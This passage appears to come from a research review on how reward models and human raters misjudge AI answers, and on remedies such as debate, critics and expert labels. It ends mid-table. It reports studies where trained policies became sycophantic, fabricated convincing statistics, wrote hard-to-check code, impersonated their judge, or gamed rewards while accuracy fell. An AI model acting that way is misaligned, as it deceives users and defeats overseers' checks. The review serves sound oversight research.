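Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a common source of human preference data. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 of these votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what makes an answer win. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 and measured 13 other features, including length, formatting and tone. Their statistical model resembles the Bradley-Terry model but splits an answer's score into contributions from its accuracy, its other features and the model that wrote it.

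The next table shows how often an average user would pick a perfectly accurate answer over a less accurate but otherwise identical one. The middle column gives the less accurate answer's estimated loss in score, and the right column gives the percentage calculated from that loss with the logistic function.

| Accuracy of the other answer | Loss in score | Chance that the perfect answer wins |
|---|---|---|
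| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Accuracy affected users' choices more than any other feature, but mostly at the bottom of the scale, where answers were badly wrong. Users were much less sensitive to smaller errors. An answer scored 7 for accuracy would win 73 per cent of the time against one scored 3, while a perfect answer would win only 57 per cent of the time against one scored 7.

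Length could outweigh the smaller errors. An answer one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long) would win 60 per cent of the time, a gain of 0.39 points. If the two effects are added, a long answer scored 7 would beat a perfect but shorter one slightly more than half the time.

Users also differed widely in how much they valued accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 per cent gave it no weight, but this assumes that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, a model in which 10 per cent of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well.

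The votes don't show whether users missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind. The language model that scored accuracy also made mistakes. When a second model rescored a sample of the answers, it agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for about 81 per cent of them. Random scoring mistakes would make accuracy seem less important to users than it is.

A reward model that reproduced the average Arena user's choices exactly would give a perfect answer only 0.29 points more than an answer scored 7. A policy trained against it could gain more by making its answers longer than by correcting their last few errors.

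### How far people prefer agreement

People might also reward answers for agreeing with them. In AI research, sycophancy means agreement or flattery that the facts don't justify. Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported that it was widespread in five AI assistants. A common explanation is that human raters reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three sets of human comparisons. The first came from Arena. For the second, HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response. For the third, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

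A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user's claim, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). The next table compares the responses people preferred with those they rejected.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
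| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Preferred responses were only modestly more agreeable than rejected ones. Excluding pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable, people chose the more agreeable response about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

Some of this preference is justified, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap varied much more, from 23.4 points in Arena to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

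Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer flattery. However, the 23.4-point gap in Arena is large, and it occurs where agreement is wrong. Arena users write their own prompts, so someone who describes a quarrel may be judging an answer about their own conduct, while crowdworkers and paid annotators usually have less at stake.

A reward model can learn to reward agreement even from examples where the user is right, because preferring true responses and preferring agreeable ones lead to the same choices in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the data to include enough cases where the better response disagrees with the user.

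### Turning a reward model into a readable rubric

OpenAI researchers developed Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO) to find out what a reward model has learned from such choices. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li et al., 2026) describes ARGO as a search for written grading instructions that lead a judge to the same choices as the reward model.

The search repeats four steps. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. A judge applies each rubric to pairs of responses that the reward model has already scored. The system rewards each rubric for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that produce a close match. Finally, the system updates the language model's instructions with feedback on its earlier attempts.

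The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures the mismatch. Suppose the reward model gives response A an 80 per cent chance of being preferred. A judge that also gives 80 per cent has a mismatch of zero, one that gives 50 per cent has 0.19, and one that gives 20 per cent has 0.83. The rubric therefore has to reproduce both which response the reward model favours and how strongly.

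Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. One of the best rubrics for the ordinary users' model ranked relevance first, concrete content such as code, lists and names second ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"), and accuracy and sound reasoning fourth. The rubric for the experts' model ranked factual and technical accuracy second, after delivering exactly what the user had asked for.

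According to the rubrics, the ordinary users' model also seemed to favour responses that accepted the user's premise and affirmed it confidently, and to penalise those that refused to guess. The experts' model seemed to penalise invented details and to favour a short refusal over a made-up answer. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training with the ordinary users' model could produce confident answers with errors that people notice only on closer review.

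One early rubric for the experts' model took one or two points off a single criterion when a response used outdated information without claiming to have looked it up. If a response falsely claimed to have checked the latest data, the rubric capped its overall score at 3. Later rubrics dropped most of these detailed rules and matched the reward model better, so the rules may be weak evidence of how the model treats outdated answers.

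The two groups' rubrics may differ partly because the groups saw different prompts and responses. The experts' advantage was also their knowledge of company policy, which is different from knowledge of the subjects that users asked about. The rubrics also only approximate the reward models, and those for the ordinary users' model correctly predicted about 76 per cent of the choices.

When Sodhi and colleagues fitted rubrics to the ordinary users' choices instead of the reward model's, accuracy reached only about 64 per cent. They think the reward model had smoothed out noise in the choices, which gave the search a cleaner target. This is plausible, because if people pick the response that their group favours only 70 per cent of the time, no rubric can predict more than 70 per cent of their individual choices. The reward model always gives the same scores to the same pair, so there is no such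 limit on predicting its choices. But if accuracy here meant agreement with the reward model, as elsewhere in the study, rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices also had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of choices.

In either case, the higher figure does not mean the reward model had become less biased. The rubric that tolerated minor inaccuracies came from the reward model's smoothed choices. Goldberg's formulas likewise removed a psychologist's inconsistency but kept the badly chosen weights.

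Appearance can outweigh function in other domains too. Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on a reward model trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked. The resulting rubrics put most weight on content, layout and typography. In one example, the reward model gave the higher score to a page with a stronger layout but broken buttons.

### Biases that exceed the raters' own

A reward model can also favour a feature more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add more of it, then rewrite the result to take it out again. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting applied to both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness, where the questions were about language research,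 the judges were three of the researchers themselves.

The four reward models in the study all learned from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent. They preferred the vaguer version in about 61 per cent, also well above the human rate. They favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery as often or slightly less.

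The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 40 per cent of the flattery pairs.

The result for jargon shows how a bias can arise without raters sharing it. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4 per cent of the time. In the controlled test, where the two versions differed in little else, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that in ordinary data such features occur together with other qualities. An expert's answer may be more thorough and also use more technical terms, and a reward model trained on many such answers can learn to score the terms themselves highly.

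These reward models had therefore learned to prefer jargon, which matched neither the correct answer nor the accepted one, since most raters who saw the two versions side by side rejected the jargon. More choices of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because jargon and quality would still occur together. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse response was also longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon, the models' preference for jargon fell to about 23 per cent and their preference for length to 45 per cent.

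Prompted judges behaved differently on flattery. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about 50 per cent of the time. Replacing human raters with such judges could therefore make sycophancy worse.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one way this might happen by training a small Llama model against judges whose rubrics either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had selected values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the result in both directions.

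### Tests of factual accuracy

A reward model with these biases may still be good at recognising facts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, includes 475 factual prompts. Each has four responses, only one of them accurate, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Some of the inaccurate responses came from models instructed to make subtle errors.

The leading reward models in their results picked the accurate response between about 69 and 85 per cent of the time. Prompted judges did similarly, ranging from 67 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 83 per cent for Claude Opus 4. One of the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored 76.7 per cent on factual accuracy and 91.7 per cent on staying on topic. The same grader can therefore recognise many factual errors and still give too much credit to long or technical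 answers.

These scores depend on labels that also came from language models. Malik and colleagues had two models label each response's accuracy independently and kept the response only if the labels agreed. This filters out errors that only one model makes, but if both models rely on the same outdated information, the outdated answer becomes the accepted one.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in this test and six others by comparing the answers of 114 models. They described the chance that a model of ability θ agrees with a question's label as

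*c* + (*d* − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is the logistic function, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how steeply agreement changes with ability, and *c* and *d* are the levels of agreement among very weak and very strong models. They fitted the curve twice for each question. In one fit, *d* was 1, so sufficiently strong models would always agree with the label. In the other, *d* was 0, so they would never agree. If the fit with *d* = 0 was better, the label was suspect. This relies on the principle behind the earlier calculation about answer keys, that a disagreement between a strong model and the key is often the key's fault.

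The method flagged 37 of 380 factual questions from RewardBench 2, about 10 per cent. Across all seven tests, a separate AI review judged 81 per cent of flagged labels to be wrong or debatable, compared with 3 per cent of unflagged ones. In one flagged case from another test, the response marked as better states that Japanese custom expects women to take the lead in business meetings. The review was not fully independent, because the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose answers triggered the flags.

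The Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 and scored 84.6 per cent on the factual questions. On preference tests, it agreed with labels flagged as wrong 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for other reward models. If the same rates applied to the flagged tenth of the factual questions, its greater agreement with bad labels would add about four points to its score, which would explain most of its lead over several competitors.

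Land and Bikel suggest that the model's unusually large training set, 40 million comparisons drawn from public data, may overlap with the tests, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to published benchmarks. They could not tell which without access to the training data. The other reward models did not show this tendency, so the result is not evidence that reward models in general learn wrong labels.

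Land and Bikel also found that all six reward models in their study were relatively better at preference tests than at multiple-choice questions with factual answers, many of them in mathematics. The differences were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations of ability among all the models. This fits the Arena estimates, in which style competes with accuracy. But the question format may also matter, because developers build reward models to compare full responses.

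### Policies trained to win approval

A reward model's moderate preference for convincing answers may cause more serious problems when a policy learns to exploit it. Wen and colleagues tested this with real evaluators, using the reading and programming tasks described earlier. For the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained it against one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programming, a model of the same size earned a reward whenever its program passed the two simplest tests.

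The researchers then recruited 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students for programming. For each task, these evaluators judged the responses that the policy gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. The next table gives the rise in approval and two measures of the evaluators' mistakes. The researchers counted false acceptances only on questions that both versions answered wrongly.

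| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely improved, and with the Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

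Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the experiment, between 71 and 90 per cent of them made more mistakes after the model's training than before.

The policy trained on the reading task made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The policy trained on programming wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on their own simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The original model's faulty attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its code was so clear that the mistake was easy to find.

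Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

### A dispute over the missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), which began as an attempt to extend the original paper's work, reports that the flaws in the reward were larger than that paper had disclosed. The code for the reading task cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story and scored only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument.

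Under these conditions the policy usually couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so there was almost nothing to reward except a more persuasive argument. When the group re-ran the original code with the Arena-based reward model, the policy's reward rose and its accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But the policy had also learned to answer about 98 per cent of questions with the same letter, either A or B.

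The group then replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, and had the policy reason before answering. This time accuracy rose during training, from 49 to 72 per cent. Training on a reward model built from human votes made the policy more truthful when enough information was available.

In a further run, the group kept the new model and the other changes but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it did not fall. Access to the story therefore explains most of the large gain in accuracy, but missing text alone doesn't explain the original decline. The older model or the different prompting must have contributed, and the group lacked the computing time to find out which.

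The group describes this run as free of reward hacking, which it defines as a rising reward together with falling accuracy. This definition excludes a policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance, though such a policy may still be learning to persuade. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness hardly changed. Only human evaluators could show whether the new policy's arguments had the same effect.

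The group did not repeat the human study or retrain policies for the other reading reward or the programming task. It found that the code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense code that people find hard to read, but nobody has measured how much this contributed to the programming result.

Wen and colleagues told the group that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often cannot check a long text. The group replies that Wen and colleagues never mentioned these limits in the paper, and that human judges who lacked the full story in earlier experiments had other help. Lang and colleagues' theory, discussed earlier, predicts problems whenever evaluators see only part of what happened, so the experiment is still relevant to such cases. But it is weak evidence about training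 in which the grader can see what it needs to check an answer.

The human measurements remain valid. People accepted more of the trained policies' wrong answers, whatever caused the policies to write them. It is still unclear how often ordinary training would produce such answers, especially with far more capable models.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

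OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

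The update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, finished the rollout on 25 April, and began to reverse it three days later.

This is the only evidence here from a widely used product, but it is less precise than an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. It calls its explanation an early assessment. The failure also mainly involved flattery and bad advice, so it doesn't show that the model became less accurate about facts.

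It does show how a developer can miss a bias by using similar human verdicts for training and testing. The thumbs-up signal rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial then measured whether users liked the resulting model. A policy that had learned to please people would do well on both. The testers' unease came instead from their judgement of how the model ought to behave, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention to that unease.

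## Tested ways of getting correct answers from fallible graders

The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update had information that OpenAI would not have gotten from more thumbs-up ratings. Extra ratings of the same kind average out random errors. To remove a systematic error, developers need information that the raters lacked, such as an objection, a source, an expert's opinion or the outcome of a later event. They need an up-to-date source to remove lag.

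### A critic for every answer

In AI safety research, "debate" means having AI systems argue opposing sides of a question in front of a judge, who may know less than they do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge grade a stronger model's work. The stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. It also played a critic, which chose whether to agree with the solution and defended that choice. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge saw only the argument for the solution.

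The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Test cases or a hidden answer determined which solutions were correct. The next table shows the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

| Task | Debater (share of tasks it solves alone) | Judge (share of tasks it solves alone) | Gain over consultancy |
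|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

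Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate of false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while the rate of false rejections stayed about the same. A model that argues alone for its solution makes the judge more likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. A critic can point to something the judge can check, such as an input on which the program fails. The critics rarely invented faults in correct solutions, and most of their mistakes were failures to object to wrong ones.

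Elasky and colleagues think false acceptances do more harm in training, because they reward flawed work, while false rejections only withhold a reward. But the policies that Yue and Vance trained to say "I don't know" show that withholding rewards can also do a lot of harm.

Debate failed on the two pairings where the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also did less checking of their own. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 per cent after hearing from a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, debate won't correct an outdated belief that the critic shares with the judge, because the critic won't object to it.

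The extra cost is small. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique per answer was enough.

### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used debate to set the reward during training. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. These runs used reference answers only to measure the results, while a separate comparison run used them as the reward.

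| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. With the judge alone, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't rely on stopping training there.

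The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50–150 words. They think debate training without such restrictions will usually teach models to exploit the judge, but acknowledge that a short critique may leave out a subtle point. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to make up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, so rebuttals can help in training even if they don't improve individual verdicts.

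In another experiment, the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better, as in ordinary preference data. The policy learned to exploit this judge even faster than the original one.

### Debate and evidence for human raters

People may revise their judgments more readily than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Advice from a single copy made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because that copy argued for the false claim as often as the true one.

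Even after a debate, people choosing between two claims were wrong 42 per cent of the time. When the final question was about a related claim instead of the one debated, their accuracy rose by 8 points, but this could easily have been chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

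Raters can also use AI to find evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking model that searches the web. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, using careful human ratings as the correct answers.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
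| AI, with people rating the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI was unsure about 280 of the sentences. It was right on 60.5 per cent of these, while the human raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3 per cent. Showing the raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

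Some of the final gain may come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round. In a later round, individual raters were 82.7 per cent accurate on the full set without help. By then the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also cite an earlier AI critic that did better than individual people, although people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

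Unlike a critic arguing from memory, a search can correct a rater's outdated beliefs. A rater who still believes that China has the largest population would probably change their verdict after seeing a current population table.

### A few careful labels or many cheap ones

Careful ratings cost more, so developers have to decide how many they can afford. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) varied the mix of accurate and cheap labels under a fixed budget. They assumed that an accurate label costs $1 and a cheap one 10 cents. They used a small language model to produce the cheap labels, then trained a larger one, Llama-3 8B, first on those and then on the accurate labels. The next table gives the best average result on three sets of language questions with two possible answers.

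| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the model couldn't learn the task from a few accurate ones. With a budget of $257, cheap labels made up 90 per cent of the best mix but only about half of the cost. With a large budget, buying only accurate labels worked best, as theory predicts when the cheap labels contain systematic errors that more data can't remove.

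A more capable model may need very few accurate labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent on a general-knowledge test after training on about ten accurate labels. But the less accurate labels in this experiment came from a small model, and human mistakes may be easier for a large model to copy than a small model's.

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, compared experts with general raters at Google Ads. They trained two small Gemini models to recognise unsafe advertisements, using either about 100,000 crowdsourced labels or fewer than 500 from experts. The next table gives each model's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

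| Model and task | Crowdsourced labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The larger model learned much more from the experts' few hundred labels than from the crowd's 100,000, while the smaller one gained almost nothing. Better selection could explain part of the gain, because the experts and the crowd labelled different examples. The experts labelled pairs of similar advertisements that a model had classified differently, and about 40 per cent of their examples were unsafe, compared with 5 per cent of the crowd's.

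A grader that agrees with experts also isn't necessarily correct. The experts' agreement with each other was only about 0.8, and Krause and Chang say many of these cases have no clear right answer. Like the reward model from policy experts that OpenAI studied with ARGO, a grader trained on these labels learns what better-informed people accept. Having few labels does help with lag, because when the advertising rules change, experts can relabel a few hundred examples much faster than a crowd can relabel 100,000.

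*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further.

### Where to look for bad labels

Developers can save expert time by asking people to check only the labels most likely to be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) does this for two datasets that test the translation of English sentences into formal logic. About 42 per cent of the items checked in each dataset contained errors, and correcting them raised leading models' scores by 11 to 23 points. The project also developed a method that uses a language model to choose which items people review, which greatly reduced the reviewing needed. Trust Functions, described earlier, instead select the labels most likely to be right.

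In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small set of human-checked comparisons to guide the labelling of a much larger one. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and could use AI tools, but made the final decision themselves. Whenever the reward model got one of these comparisons wrong, the system found similar comparisons with unverified labels and had language models relabel them, using the human decisions as examples. After eight rounds, automatic filters extended the process to tens of millions of comparisons, of which 26 million went into the final training data. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven tests.

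The automatic stage keeps a comparison's existing label without checking it again if the reward model is already confident that the label is right. A wrong label that matches the reward model's own mistake therefore stays in the data. This might help explain why Land and Bikel found that the Llama version agreed unusually often with labels they had flagged as wrong, although they could not establish the cause.

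### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

A grader can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and developers can't detect this from a label that records only the verdict. Many newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response, so developers can check the reasons too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons that models and human experts gave for their choices. In one example, the experts preferred a set of advertisements that named the product and stayed under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 chose the same set and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but its reasons, that the set was labelled "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji, matched none of the experts'. Overall, even the best models gave only about 40 per cent of the experts' reasons.

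Wang and colleagues then trained reward models in two ways. They rewarded one version for any correct verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts', so a correct verdict with the wrong reasons earned nothing.

| Measure, for a 30-billion-parameter model | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on two tests of reward models | 80.3% | 84.6% |
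| Share of the experts' reasons given (25% before training) | 21% | 37% |
| Creative-writing score of a policy trained against it | 62.0% | 69.1% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. The share that praised the chosen response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that the reasons behind a grader's verdicts matter when a policy trains against the grader. Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on a set of expert preferences (74.7 and 74.1 per cent). But the reasons were wrong for 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

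Across the seven reward models used for training, ordinary accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test set. A score that counted a verdict only when both it and its reasons were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Seven is a small sample, and three of the models were versions of Qwen3-14B. Rewarding right reasons also improved the policies' average scores by about two points.

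This remedy suits biases that the raters don't share, such as the reward models' preference for jargon. It works less well when the label itself is wrong. For most of their data, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference reasons after seeing which response was labelled better. If an outdated label favoured "China", Gemini would have to justify that choice, and training would then reward the grader for repeating the justification. Wang and colleagues used reasons written by people, which are expensive to collect and can contain the same mistake as the verdict.

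### Letting events decide

Some questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers can train a model to forecast events, wait until the outcomes are known, and reward it for accuracy. One common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

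*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is lowest when *p* = *q*, whatever people believed at the time. The last term comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. Outcomes are therefore noisy labels, but the noise is random and averages out over many questions.

It can take many questions to distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If events have a true probability of 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 has an average squared-error penalty of 0.21, and an overconfident one who says 90 averages 0.25. On a single question, the overconfident forecaster still has a 70 per cent chance of scoring better. It takes about 84 independent questions before the expected difference in their average penalties is twice its standard error.

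The Hodgkin's disease study described earlier shows the advantage, because only the formula fitted to actual survival times could predict survival.

The main drawback is having to wait for the outcome. Developers can avoid this by using events that have already happened, but only since the model's training data ended, and then they have to stop its search tools from finding the outcomes. Someone also has to decide what happened, and may get it wrong. Many tasks have no outcome to check against, such as judging how good an essay is, whether advice about a quarrel was fair, or what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted.

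### Refreshing the key

For questions about current facts, the easiest way to fix outdated answers is to look them up again. The automated search that Jiang and colleagues used was about 90 per cent accurate, so replacing a whole key with its results would help if more than about 10 per cent of the old answers were wrong. That seems likely for the time-sensitive questions they studied. For questions whose answers don't change, doing so could make a good key worse, for example by raising the share of wrong answers from 3 per cent to about 10 per cent.

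A safer method is to have people check only the answers that the search contradicts. For the time-sensitive questions in TriviaQA, they would check about 371 of every 1,000 answers. The check would miss any question where the search found a page as old as the answer key, and developers would have to repeat it regularly. It also depends on a published answer, so it can't settle a question that researchers still dispute.

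### When the majority is wrong

Combining several verdicts is another way to reduce errors. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 per cent before a debate to 65.3 per cent after it. None of their methods for combining AI judges gave a significant improvement. Voting does little when the judges make the same mistakes, as Yue and Vance also found with the panels they tested.

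*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The numbers in the next table are made up.

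| Answer | Actual votes | Average prediction | Difference |
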